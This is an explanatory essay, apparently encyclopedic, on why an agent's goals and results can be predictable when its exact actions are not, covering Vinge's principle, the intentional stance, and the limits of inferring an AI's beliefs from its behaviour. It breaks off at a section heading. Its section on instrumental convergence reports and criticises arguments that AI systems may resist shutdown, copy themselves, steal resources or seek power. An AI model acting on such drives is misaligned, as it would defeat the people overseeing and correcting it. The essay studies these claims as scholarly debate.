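# Predicting what an intelligent agent wants and predicting what it will do

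## What it means to predict an agent's goals, actions and results

Predicting an intelligent agent can mean predicting what it wants, what it will do, or what will result. It is often possible to predict one of these without being able to predict the others. Anyone who follows chess can say that the world champion wants to win and will probably beat a club player, but almost none of them could name the champion's next ten moves. Mathematicians and computer scientists have argued about this difference since the first electronic computers, largely because people who build a machine that outdoes them at some task may know what the machine is for without knowing how it will do it.

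The standard everyday example comes from *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He imagines visiting a distant city, where a local friend drives him to the airport. He has no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but he is sure that they will reach the airport. He would be just as sure if the friend lived across town and every turn were different.

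Most prediction works differently. An astronomer who wants next year's planetary positions starts from today's and calculates forward. Sometimes there is a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, it shows heads after a hundred minutes, and nobody has to work through the hundred turns. But the coin's rule also gives every state along the way, such as tails at minute 37. The passenger's method predicts the arrival at the airport but none of the junctions on the way, and it doesn't require knowing the starting point. The passenger does need to know that the friend wants the passenger to make the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. The passenger can believe that the friend knows the city without knowing any street names.

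One reader commented under the post that there is nothing strange here. With a thermostat set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The objection seems right, and it shows how little intelligence the effect requires. The thermostat and the driver both adjust their actions to the circumstances to bring about the same end, so a change in circumstances changes the actions but mostly not the result.

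Another reader brought up pinball, where everybody knows the ball will end in the hole at the bottom even though nobody can trace its path off the bumpers. The best answer in that thread was that this prediction needs no knowledge of aims, because the ending follows from how the ball tends to bounce at each bumper. With a chess champion, the observer also has to know that the champion is trying to win, because the observer's odds for each separate move are not enough to predict the result.

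### Agent, observer, plan and result

The observer is whoever makes the prediction, and the agent is whoever the prediction is about. The agent's goal is what its choices aim at, which one can write as a ranking of results or as a number (a utility) attached to each result. The plan is the particular series of actions by which the agent pursues the goal, such as specific turns at specific junctions or chess moves in a specific order. The result is the state of the world that the actions lead to, described coarsely. For example, "White wins" covers an enormous number of final positions, and "we reach the airport" covers every road there.

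A coarse forecast can still be informative. Yudkowsky argues that "Kasparov wins" is vague but risky, because a vast set of final positions would refute it. "The game will end" is nearly certain, so it conveys almost nothing. A fair test of a forecast is how probable the result would be if nobody were aiming at it. A car that turned at random would seldom reach the airport, so a confident forecast that it will arrive conveys information about the driver.

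Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict the result either. An observer who knows that two evenly matched players both want to win still can't tell which one will. To predict the result, the observer must also have some idea of how able the agent is and what stands in its way.

That ability matters here mainly in comparison with the observer's own. An agent's capability advantage is how much better it is than the observer at finding actions that reach a given goal in a given domain. The friend has an advantage over his visitor on the streets of this city, but none over his neighbour, and in the visitor's home town the visitor would probably have the advantage. Garry Kasparov, world chess champion from 1985 to 2000, had an enormous advantage over nearly everyone at chess, but not necessarily at driving. Whether an agent is unpredictable therefore depends on the observer and the domain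 as well as on the agent.

The car ride and the chess game also differ in why the observer can't predict the actions. The visitor in the car lacks a map, and with one and the traffic reports he might predict most of the turns. A chess spectator can see all the pieces, and the rules fit on a page, but he can't work out what follows from them. The airport example is therefore good evidence that results can be easier to predict than actions, but rather poor evidence about superior minds, since the passenger might be smarter than the driver.

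### Putting a number on the advantage

Chess has a well-tested measure of how much better one player is than another. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised a system that gives each player a number based on past results. If d is a player's Elo rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. For a gap of 400 points the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. For 800 points it gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

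An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the probability of winning. A player who averages 0.91 over a hundred games might have won 91 and lost 9, or won 82 and drawn 18. Ratings can be compared only between players whose results link them, directly or through common opponents, so the difference between ratings on two unconnected lists is meaningless.

The formula is useful here because it doesn't refer to moves. Yudkowsky asks what it means for a weak player like himself to believe that Kasparov is better than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. If he tries to guess the next move, he can only pick the best one he can find, and he will pick the same move whichever of them is playing. His belief that Kasparov is stronger therefore affects only how much probability he gives to a Kasparov win, as against a draw or a win for Mr. G. If Kasparov is rated 200 points higher,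 the formula gives him an expected score of about 0.76, and a spectator who knows only the ratings can use that figure without understanding any of the positions.

This example involves three people and two skill gaps that are easy to confuse. How well the spectator can predict Kasparov's moves depends, if it depends on skill at all, on the gap between Kasparov and the spectator, while how well he can predict the winner depends on the gap between Kasparov and Mr. G. If a second Kasparov replaced Mr. G, the spectator would still be unable to predict the moves, and he could no longer predict the winner either. The two gaps are the same when the observer is also the opponent. Most writers have this case in mind, and it is where being baffled by the moves fits best with being sure of the result.

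### From Turing's surprises to Vinge's principle

The modern discussion starts with Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers turned this into the claim that a machine can never surprise its makers. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out too hastily what to expect and made mistakes. He thought the claim rested on the fallacy that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences, a mistake to which he believed philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone.

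Turing could have avoided many of those surprises by being more careful, so they show little about agents that outclass their observers. A later passage in the same paper is more relevant to such agents. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", yet still able to some extent to predict his pupil's behaviour. He also described a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. As he described it, the program had no goal, and its unpredictable replies led to no predictable result. Even a small program can behave unpredictably, so unpredictability alone is not a sign of intelligence.

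Ten years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the problem its best-known wording, that learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". The line, which writers on AI safety still quote, is the subheading of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The body of the article gives the example of checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them, with tactics that "may be quite unforeseen". Wiener excluded games like tic-tac-toe, where a player can survey every possibility and a complete theory exists. He also allowed that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they make, but he worried that they might do so only after the machine had finished its task. On this account, the observer's difficulty is lack of time, and a prediction is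 useful only if the observer makes it before the machine acts.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the most famous of the checkers programs, replied in the same journal that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by the programmer's rules. In comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) still complained of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

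Samuel had a point about goals, since he had built his program to try to win at checkers. But his reply does not address Wiener's observation about tactics. The moves that beat a programmer follow from rules he wrote, yet he fails to foresee them because he cannot work out the rules' consequences in his head. Assuming that he could is the fallacy Turing identified.

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with artificially enhanced intelligence, and the natural sequel was a story about the first enhanced human. Vinge says in a note in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* that he never wrote it. He once tried something similar, but the editor John W. Campbell rejected it, saying "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." (Retellings sometimes say that Campbell rejected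 the sequel itself.) An author can say that a character is a genius and what the genius wants, but to show the genius at work, the author has to come up with the clever plan.

Vinge concluded from this that once such minds exist, the world will pass beyond human understanding. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), a survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quotes replies from two people who thought he had gone too far. The physicist Michael Nielsen called it ridiculous to say that no useful predictions would be possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that anyone who could work out the values of the people who create the first superintelligence might be able to say a good deal about the world it would produce, since the superintelligence would have the power to make the world fit those values. For this to work, as with the airport ride, the observer must have the goal right and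 the agent must be able to reach it.

Yudkowsky's posts of October 2008 took this middle position and stated it more carefully. In one, *Expected Creative Surprises*, he describes playing a stronger opponent. He cannot predict the opponent's exact moves, but he can predict that the opponent will win, and the more a move surprises him, the surer he becomes of losing. (Readers pointed out that random moves are also surprising, but a player who makes them loses.) Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, later introduced the terms "Vinge's principle" and "Vingean uncertainty". Vinge's principle is the claim that, where perfect play is out of reach, a less capable observer cannot predict a more capable agent's exact actions. The usual argument is that anyone who could predict them could play equally well by copying them. Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of an agent's actions, and more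 sure of their result, because the agent is more capable. Vinge might not have recognised his view in the second term, because the Arbital article, as Yampolskiy quotes it, explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds better than their own.

This literature mixes two claims. The first is that an observer can know exactly what an agent wants and still not know what it will do. This can happen even when the agent has no advantage over the observer, as the example of the passenger with the ordinary friend shows. The second is that the agent's plan becomes harder to foresee as its advantage over the observer grows. Yampolskiy makes both claims. He defines unpredictability as the inability to say precisely and consistently which actions a system will take "even if we know terminal goals of the system", and then proposes, as a simple heuristic, that an observer's surprise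 is proportional to the difference in intelligence. He gives no measurements for the heuristic, and it does not follow from Vinge's principle, which is only that exact prediction fails once the agent is ahead. The principle would still hold if an observer fell short of exact prediction by about the same amount whether the agent was 400 or 800 points better.

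## What a goal settles about the plan and what it leaves open

When people seem to predict an action from a goal alone, they are often also relying on facts they hardly notice knowing. If you know that a woman at a stop wants the number 12 bus, you can predict that she will put out her arm when it comes, because you also know that she can see the bus, that drivers stop only when somebody signals, and that she has no better way of stopping one. A passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport knows the friend's goal just as well, but without similar background knowledge he can't predict which way the car will turn.

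### Treating the agent as sensible

In the 1970s the philosopher Daniel Dennett named this everyday method the intentional stance. His main example was a chess computer. You could try to predict its next move from physics, by following the currents through its circuits, or from its design, by working through its program. Dennett thought the better machines of the day had become too complicated for even their designers to predict in either way. An opponent does better to treat the computer as if it wanted to win and knew the rules and the position, then work out its best move and expect it to make that move.

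The stance doesn't require any view about what goes on inside the agent. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description helps people guess what bears will do as the climate changes, whether or not bears have that belief. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, thinks the stance is increasingly useful for AI agents too, and observes that even an agent's operator asks what it was trying to do when it books the wrong flight.

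In chess, an observer using the stance can predict an exact move only if they can tell which move is best. If the computer's king is in check and it has only one legal move, anyone can predict that move. In most positions several moves look reasonable, and an observer who is a weak player will often pick the wrong one.

Even babies seem to expect an agent to reach its goal by the most efficient means the situation allows. The psychologists György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues drew this conclusion in 1995 from an experiment with twelve-month-olds. They showed the babies an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle, and repeated it until the babies lost interest. When the barrier was then removed, the babies looked longer if the small circle made its old jump than if it went straight across, although they had never seen it go straight before.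 (In such experiments, longer looking usually means that a baby finds something unexpected.) Babies who had first watched the circle jump with nothing in its way showed no such difference.

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned that expectation into a calculation in 2009. They assumed that an agent usually, but not always, picks actions that serve its goal well:

P(action | goal, situation) ∝ exp(β × Q)

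Here Q is how well the action serves the goal, provided the agent goes on acting sensibly afterwards, and β is how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it picks at random. At β = 2 it picks an action about 7.4 times as often as one that is worse by one unit. An observer who sees the actions and wants to know the goal can then apply Bayes's rule:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal)

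Baker and his colleagues called this inverse planning. Volunteers watched a figure move around a simple map with three marked places and judged where it was heading. Their judgements closely matched the model's probabilities.

The same equations can predict actions from a known goal, but to compute Q, the observer must know the map, assume that the agent knows it too, and do the agent's planning himself. This is easy on a small map, which is why the method works so well there. Even then, he gets only a probability for each action, and two actions with nearly the same Q get nearly the same probability.

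### What goes into a choice

The standard theory of rational choice makes clear what the observer would need to know. The agent gives each available action a an expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × u(w)

and takes the action for which this is highest. The sum runs over every way w that the world might turn out. The agent multiplies how much it values w by how likely it thinks w would be if it did a, and adds up the results. Levine gives the classical argument for this picture, a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It covers any agent whose preferences between gambles are complete, free of cycles, free of sudden jumps, and unaffected by mixing the same third gamble into both. Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising an expected utility. As Levine also notes, doing the sums exactly would often take unlimited computing power, so a real agent can at best approximate them.

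The agent's choice therefore depends on its goal (u), its beliefs (P), the available options, and how much computation it does. Even if the goal stays the same, changing any of the other three can change the action.

Suppose Sam wants milk for breakfast. Having milk is worth 10 points to him, and every ten minutes of travel subtracts 1 point. A round trip takes ten minutes to the corner shop and thirty to the supermarket, and he only has time to try one. He thinks the corner shop has a 90% chance of having milk and the supermarket a 99% chance.

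| What differs | Corner shop | Supermarket | Sam's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9.0 − 1.0 = 8.0 | 9.9 − 3.0 = 6.9 | Corner shop |
| Beliefs: he hears that the corner shop's fridge may have failed, and puts its chance at 50% | 5.0 − 1.0 = 4.0 | 9.9 − 3.0 = 6.9 | Supermarket |
| Options: he can borrow a bicycle, which cuts the trips to 4 and 10 minutes | 9.0 − 0.4 = 8.6 | 9.9 − 1.0 = 8.9 | Supermarket |
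| Computation: he works out that the corner shop has probably run out, and puts its chance at 10% | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0.0 | 9.9 − 3.0 = 6.9 | Supermarket |

The second row is the same whether or not the fridge has really failed, because Sam acts on what he believes. So does a machine. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone whose map marks a motorway as the customer's address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. The drone's goal is harmless, but an observer who knew the goal and not the mistake in the map would look for the drone in the wrong place.

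The row about computation concerns whether Sam draws a conclusion from facts he already knows, which is easy to mistake for another change of belief. Suppose he has known all along that the corner shop gets its milk at nine each morning, that yesterday was a public holiday, and that nobody delivers on holidays. If he puts these facts together at half past seven, he will realise that the last delivery was two days ago and the milk has probably sold out, but he won't if he is still half asleep. An observer with a complete list of the facts Sam knows still can't say where he will go without knowing whether he will draw that conclusion.

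The goal also has to be described in more detail than people usually give. "Sam wants milk" is true in every row, but it leaves out how much he minds the walk. If each ten minutes of walking took only a tenth of a point off an option's score, he would go to the supermarket even in the starting case (9.6 against 8.9).

Now suppose the observer knows all of this, and Sam is walking to the supermarket, which is three blocks east and three blocks north of his home. The shortest routes are six blocks long, and there are 20 of them. For a shop ten blocks east and ten north, there would be 184,756. The shortest routes all have the same expected utility, so the theory gives no reason to predict one over another. Sam may habitually take one of them, and an observer who has watched him before may know which, but the habit can't be worked out from Sam's goal. If Sam has no habit and is equally likely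 to take any of the 20 routes, the best anyone can do is give each a 5% chance, while remaining almost certain that he will arrive.

### When two sets of beliefs fit everything the agent has done

One remedy is to watch the agent for long enough to learn its beliefs, and Bellot and colleagues worked out how much this can reveal. They assume that the agent has, or behaves as if it had, a causal model of the world, which predicts what would happen if somebody changed something. The agent makes whichever decision has the highest expected utility under that model. The observer can't see the model, but he sees the situations, the decisions and the consequences. He also sees the utility Y, on a scale from 0 to 1, so he knows the goal. The agent tries every decision at least occasionally, and the observer has unlimited data. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that in the setting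 where the observer watched it, its model gives the right probabilities for the consequences of every decision.

Somebody then changes the setting by fixing a variable Z at the value z, and the agent knows about the change. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because the agent would prefer a different decision under every model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

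The main theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision d*. Write c for what the agent can see when it decides. Take the cases in which the observer saw the agent choose some other decision d. Let p be the share of them with Z = z, let q be the share in which the agent also saw c, and let m be the average utility in the cases that q counts. Let p′, q′ and m′ be the same three figures for d*. The observer can rule out d* if, and only if, there is a d for which

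mq / (1 − p + q) > (m′q′ + 1 − p′) / (1 − p′ + q′)

The left side is the lowest average utility that d could have under any model that fits the data, and the right side is the highest that d* could have. If the left side is greater, the agent won't choose d*. Otherwise, some model fits the data and makes d* the better choice.

The formula is easier to follow when the agent sees nothing special before deciding, because both denominators then become 1. In a share p of the cases the observer watched, Z already had the value z, and these show how each decision turns out. In the remaining share, 1 − p, Z had some other value, and the data don't show what would have happened if it had been changed to z. The observer has to count all of these as failures for d in the worst case and as successes for d* in the best case.

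The running example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, Z. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient is. The AI is about to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The table gives each type's outcome in the clinic where the observer watched the AI, and what two possible world models, A and B, imply for patients on the second drug.

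| Patient type | Z in the clinic | Good outcome in the clinic (treatment 0 / 1) | On the second drug, model A (0 / 1) | On the second drug, model B (0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share with a good outcome | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

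The two models make the same predictions about everything that happens in the clinic, so nobody could distinguish them using its records. But an AI with model A would give the new patients treatment 1, while an AI with model B would give them treatment 0.

The bounds follow from the same table. In the clinic, 40% of patients have Z = 1. Treatment 1 works for all of them, and treatment 0 works for half. Nobody has information about the other 60%, so among the new patients treatment 1 could help anywhere from 40% to 100%, and treatment 0 anywhere from 20% to 80%. The difference between treatment 1 and treatment 0 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and at most 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The AI might believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4. Before any observations the range would have been from −1 to 1, so the observer has learned something, but not enough to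 rule out either treatment.

Watching the same clinic for longer wouldn't help. In this simple case, the inequality requires two probabilities to add up to more than 1, and neither can be larger than the share of observed cases in which Z = z. The inequality can therefore hold only if that share is more than half. With Z = 1 in only 40% of cases, the observer couldn't have ruled out a treatment, whatever the patients' outcomes.

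Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions, which mostly widens the bounds. If the AI's model of the clinic is only approximately right, with errors of up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, −0.4 and −0.8 become −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues a proxy for health that is good at least 90% of the time when the real measure is good, they become −0.64 and −0.82. If the AI knows that something about the new setting has changed but nobody specifies how, the observer can't rule out anything. In that case, data on the new patients' blood pressure can make the AI somewhat more predictable, if the AI has the data too. The bounds also narrow if the observer watches the AI in several settings or knows something about the causal structure behind the outcomes.

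None of this depends on the agent being more capable than the observer. The observer might be a much better doctor than the AI, and might know which treatment is best for patients on the second drug. He still wouldn't know which treatment the AI believes is best, because he has never seen it act on that belief. The chess spectator has a different problem, since he can see the whole position.

Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that an observer who knows an agent's goal can recover its beliefs by testing it under enough different deliberate changes to its environment. Suppose a hidden variable determines which of two treatments works, and the observer varies the probability of each of its values. At the probability where the agent switches treatments, it must consider the two equally good, which gives the observer an equation for its beliefs about their effects. If the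 agent makes the best possible choice under every change, the observer can repeat this test to recover its causal model exactly, at least for everything that affects its utility. Levine adds that when the observer doesn't know the goal, many different pairs of goal and causal model fit the same behaviour.

### Means that many goals share

Another line of work holds that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goal can still predict some of its means, because certain things are useful for almost any goal. The best-known version comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In the talk published as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he argues that unless a chess robot is designed very carefully, it will resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives*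 (2013), a chess robot will develop subgoals of getting more computing power and money, because it needs computing power to run its algorithms and could spend money on chess books and tutors.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) replies that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its makers defined. The program chooses among legal moves, and stealing a computer is not one of them. This is right about ordinary chess programs, and it shows how much a program's behavior depends on the options it has. The reply is less convincing against Omohundro's robot, which can act in the world and buy chess books.

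Nick Bostrom named the idea instrumental convergence and gave the usual list of examples: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and resources. His statement of it combines two claims that critics have since separated, that having these things would help with a wide range of goals and that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him with his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would serve many of his goals but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, since he has other goals too. An observer who wants to predict actions needs the second claim, and whether it holds depends on what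 the agent would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives, as well as on usefulness.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove something of the kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the future reward it could get from there by acting as well as possible, averaged over the rewards it might have. Their theorems, as Thorstad restates them, concern two states where the options open from one include a relabelled copy of those open from the other. For most ways of shuffling the rewards among states, the state with more options gives at least as much power, and under some further conditions moving there is at least as likely to be optimal. For example, a far-sighted agent might have to choose between shutting down for good and entering a room with two places to settle. If three different rewards are shuffled among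 these three places, shutdown gets the highest in only a third of the shuffles, so entering the room is optimal in the rest.

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. If it values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut down, however many shuffles would have had it do otherwise. He also thinks we can't learn much from the shuffles about how lucky it is that the agent behaves this way. He then proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it might count sheep. Dreamland has more options than either room in the original example, so the theorem implies that most agents should prefer to go there and count sheep, which would solve the problem. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much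 the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want. This seems a strong objection to taking predictions directly from the theorem, though it doesn't show that real choices between shutting down and carrying on are like Dreamland.

Gallow's approach is more general. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and an observer who knows nothing about her desires. The observer expects every possible world to satisfy those desires equally well, thinks each world is as likely to satisfy them more than expected as less, and learns nothing about how much she likes one world from how much she likes another. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. If she has n acts to choose from, and outcomes are described fully enough to include which act she chose, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 25% when there are three,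 so the observer can't rule out any of them.

But Gallow does find three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act leads to one world for certain, its expected utility is just how much Sia likes that world. If it might lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, its expected utility is the average of four likings, which varies less (half as much, if the likings follow a normal distribution). The more certain act is therefore more likely to have an extreme value, which makes it more often the best available and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, their probabilities of being the best are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

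Another bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. With five prizes and no reason to expect her to like one more than another, the first has only a one in five chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. The remaining bias, which Gallow finds in many decisions but not all, is towards keeping her present desires. It is the only one of the biases already on Bostrom's list.

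He doesn't find a general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk. Preferring to have later choices also differs from preferring to stay alive. In one example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, after which, if she survives, she gets the same choice again. Since more plans begin with playing than with stopping, an agent with random desires will probably play. A bias towards an option also doesn't have to make that option likely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

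The main reply, Tarsney's (2025) *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends convergence. It treats power as the range of gambles over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one path offers every gamble that another does and some more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to take the first path than the second. If the first path extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it. Survival and free information are useful in this sense, because a living agent can usually choose to do nothing and an informed agent can ignore what it has learned. Tarsney admits that real options are seldom related this way, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

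Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One path lets the agent eliminate any one of them and gives the other nine equal chances. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that likes nine outcomes and hates one will take the first path, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 11/12, while an agent that likes only one will take the second, where its expected utility is 1/4 rather than 1/9. An observer who doesn't know how many outcomes the agent likes can't predict which path it will take. Tarsney makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants.

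Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Gallow's even odds apply to single choices between two acts. Tarsney's agents choose between menus, and Gallow also finds a bias towards larger menus. They differ mainly over how often a real plan for getting resources or power offers a larger menu without serious drawbacks. Replying to comments on a draft of his paper, Gallow said that power-seeking plans are more likely to be chosen because there are more of them, but less likely because they are less predictable, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger in the case the commenters had raised.

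Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the more basic difficulty that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

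The assumption of complete ignorance is also questionable. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that Gallow's negative results hold at least under that assumption, but AI developers aren't completely ignorant. They train a system on particular tasks, which makes some goals more likely than others. This could make power-seeking either more or less likely than in Gallow's calculations. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of successive versions of the language model OLMo-3, treats convergence as a claim that holds only under some conditions, and says that the critics have changed "the empirical burden". That seems right, since the theorems alone don't establish how strongly a particular trained system will tend to seek resources.

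### Predicting a kind of step

Even if an observer has good reason to think that an agent will seek resources, he can predict only the kind of step it will take, which is much less than predicting the particular step. An AI system that needs money might earn it, borrow it or steal it, and it could do each of these in a vast number of ways.

Sam's walk to the supermarket shows that a goal can settle one part of a plan and leave another open. Suppose a river runs from west to east across the second of the three blocks he has to walk north, with a bridge on each of the four streets he might use. All 20 of his shortest routes cross the river exactly once, so an observer can predict with certainty that he will cross it, but not which bridge he will use. The four bridges carry 4, 6, 6 and 4 of the routes, so if Sam picks evenly among the routes, the chances are 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. If the council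 closed three of the bridges, the observer would also know which bridge he would use.

Where instrumental convergence holds, people can predict that an agent with almost any goal will probably need money or computing power, and that may be enough reason to watch bank accounts and data centres. To stop the agent from getting these resources, they would also need to know every way it could get them, including ways they have never thought of.

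## Why exact prediction of a better player seems to require equal skill

The usual case for Vinge's principle is that an observer who could predict all of a better player's moves could copy them and play just as well. Most claims that superior agents are unpredictable rest on this argument from imitation. For an agent who is better than the observer at some game, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose the observer can name the move that the agent would make in every position.
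2. In a game of his own, he can then work out what the agent would do in his place, and do it.
3. He makes the same moves as the agent, so he gets the same results against any opponent.
4. He is therefore at least as good as the agent.
5. But the agent is better than he is, so in at least one position he can't name the agent's move.

In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky attributed a sweeping version of this claim to Vinge's school of thought. In that version, you must play at the level of Deep Blue (the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997) to know where it will move, so the future after the creation of superhuman minds is "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky placed himself in a different school. His own version, in the October 2008 post about playing a stronger opponent, covers only the moves. He added that equal skill wouldn't be enough to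 predict them, because you would also have to foresee the opponent's limitations and errors, which is a problem of psychology rather than chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also uses the Deep Blue example. It excludes domains where perfect play is possible and requires the observer to predict "without machine aid".

Yampolskiy turned the argument into a proof by contradiction about intelligence in general. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately. The word "all" matters in the subtitle of the version he published in 2020, *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent*, because the contradiction arises only if the person can predict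 every decision.

### From naming a move to making it

In chess, anyone who can name a move can make it, but in many other activities a person can predict an action without being able to perform it. A spectator may know exactly where a tennis champion is about to serve and still be unable to serve there. A small investor may foresee that a central bank will buy billions in bonds but be unable to do the same. The argument applies only to being better at choosing what to do, which is also what "capability advantage" means here.

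The observer must also be able to predict the agent in positions from the observer's own games. A fan who has memorised Kasparov's published games can name every move in them, but this won't help him once an opponent plays something new.

Yampolskiy's proof is also weak where it infers that someone who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence must be as smart. A beginner could play two grandmasters by post, taking White against one and Black against the other, and copy each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He would be certain to score one point from the two games. He would be playing grandmaster chess without understanding it, because the moves would come from the grandmasters. Yampolskiy can conclude at most that a person who could predict every decision would have access to something that chooses as well as the superintelligence does, possibly a machine.

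### Working through the program, or running a copy

A reader commented under Arbital's article that a person could carry out Deep Blue's computations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. Turing did this in 1952 with a chess program of his own, taking about half an hour over each move in a game against his colleague Alick Glennie. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person examining one position a second without stopping would need more than 1,100 years to find the same move.

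The commenter concluded that Vinge's principle doesn't apply to Deep Blue unless there is a time limit. This is correct, but the person with the paper isn't a counterexample to the argument from imitation. With unlimited time, he can predict every move Deep Blue would make and play it himself, so he is as good as Deep Blue. With three minutes a move, he can neither predict Deep Blue's moves nor play as well as it does. The argument holds as long as the observer has the same amount of time to predict a move as to play one.

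Running a copy is much quicker. Anyone with the same program, hardware and settings can enter the position on a second machine and see the move. Even this can fail, because many chess programs search on several processors at once, and small differences in timing can change the move. An observer who has the copy can also use it to play, so the two together are as strong as the agent. Arbital's phrase "without machine aid" excludes this case. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the principle doesn't limit what people can find out in advance by testing. The main difficulty with testing a copy is that it will do what the original does only if it receives the same inputs, and some of those, such as next month's emails, don't exist yet.

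A correct prediction can also come too late. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) imagine a cook who chooses each morning among thousands of breakfasts. Scientists scan him and his apartment the evening before, and a computer simulates the night and morning in full detail. The simulation gets his breakfast right, but it may not finish until after he has eaten. Krumm and Müller argue that this delay doesn't matter for free will, but it matters to an imitator or to an observer who wants to act on the prediction. A player who needed a week to predict each move could copy Kasparov in a correspondence game but not in a tournament.

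### How many moves the observer must get wrong

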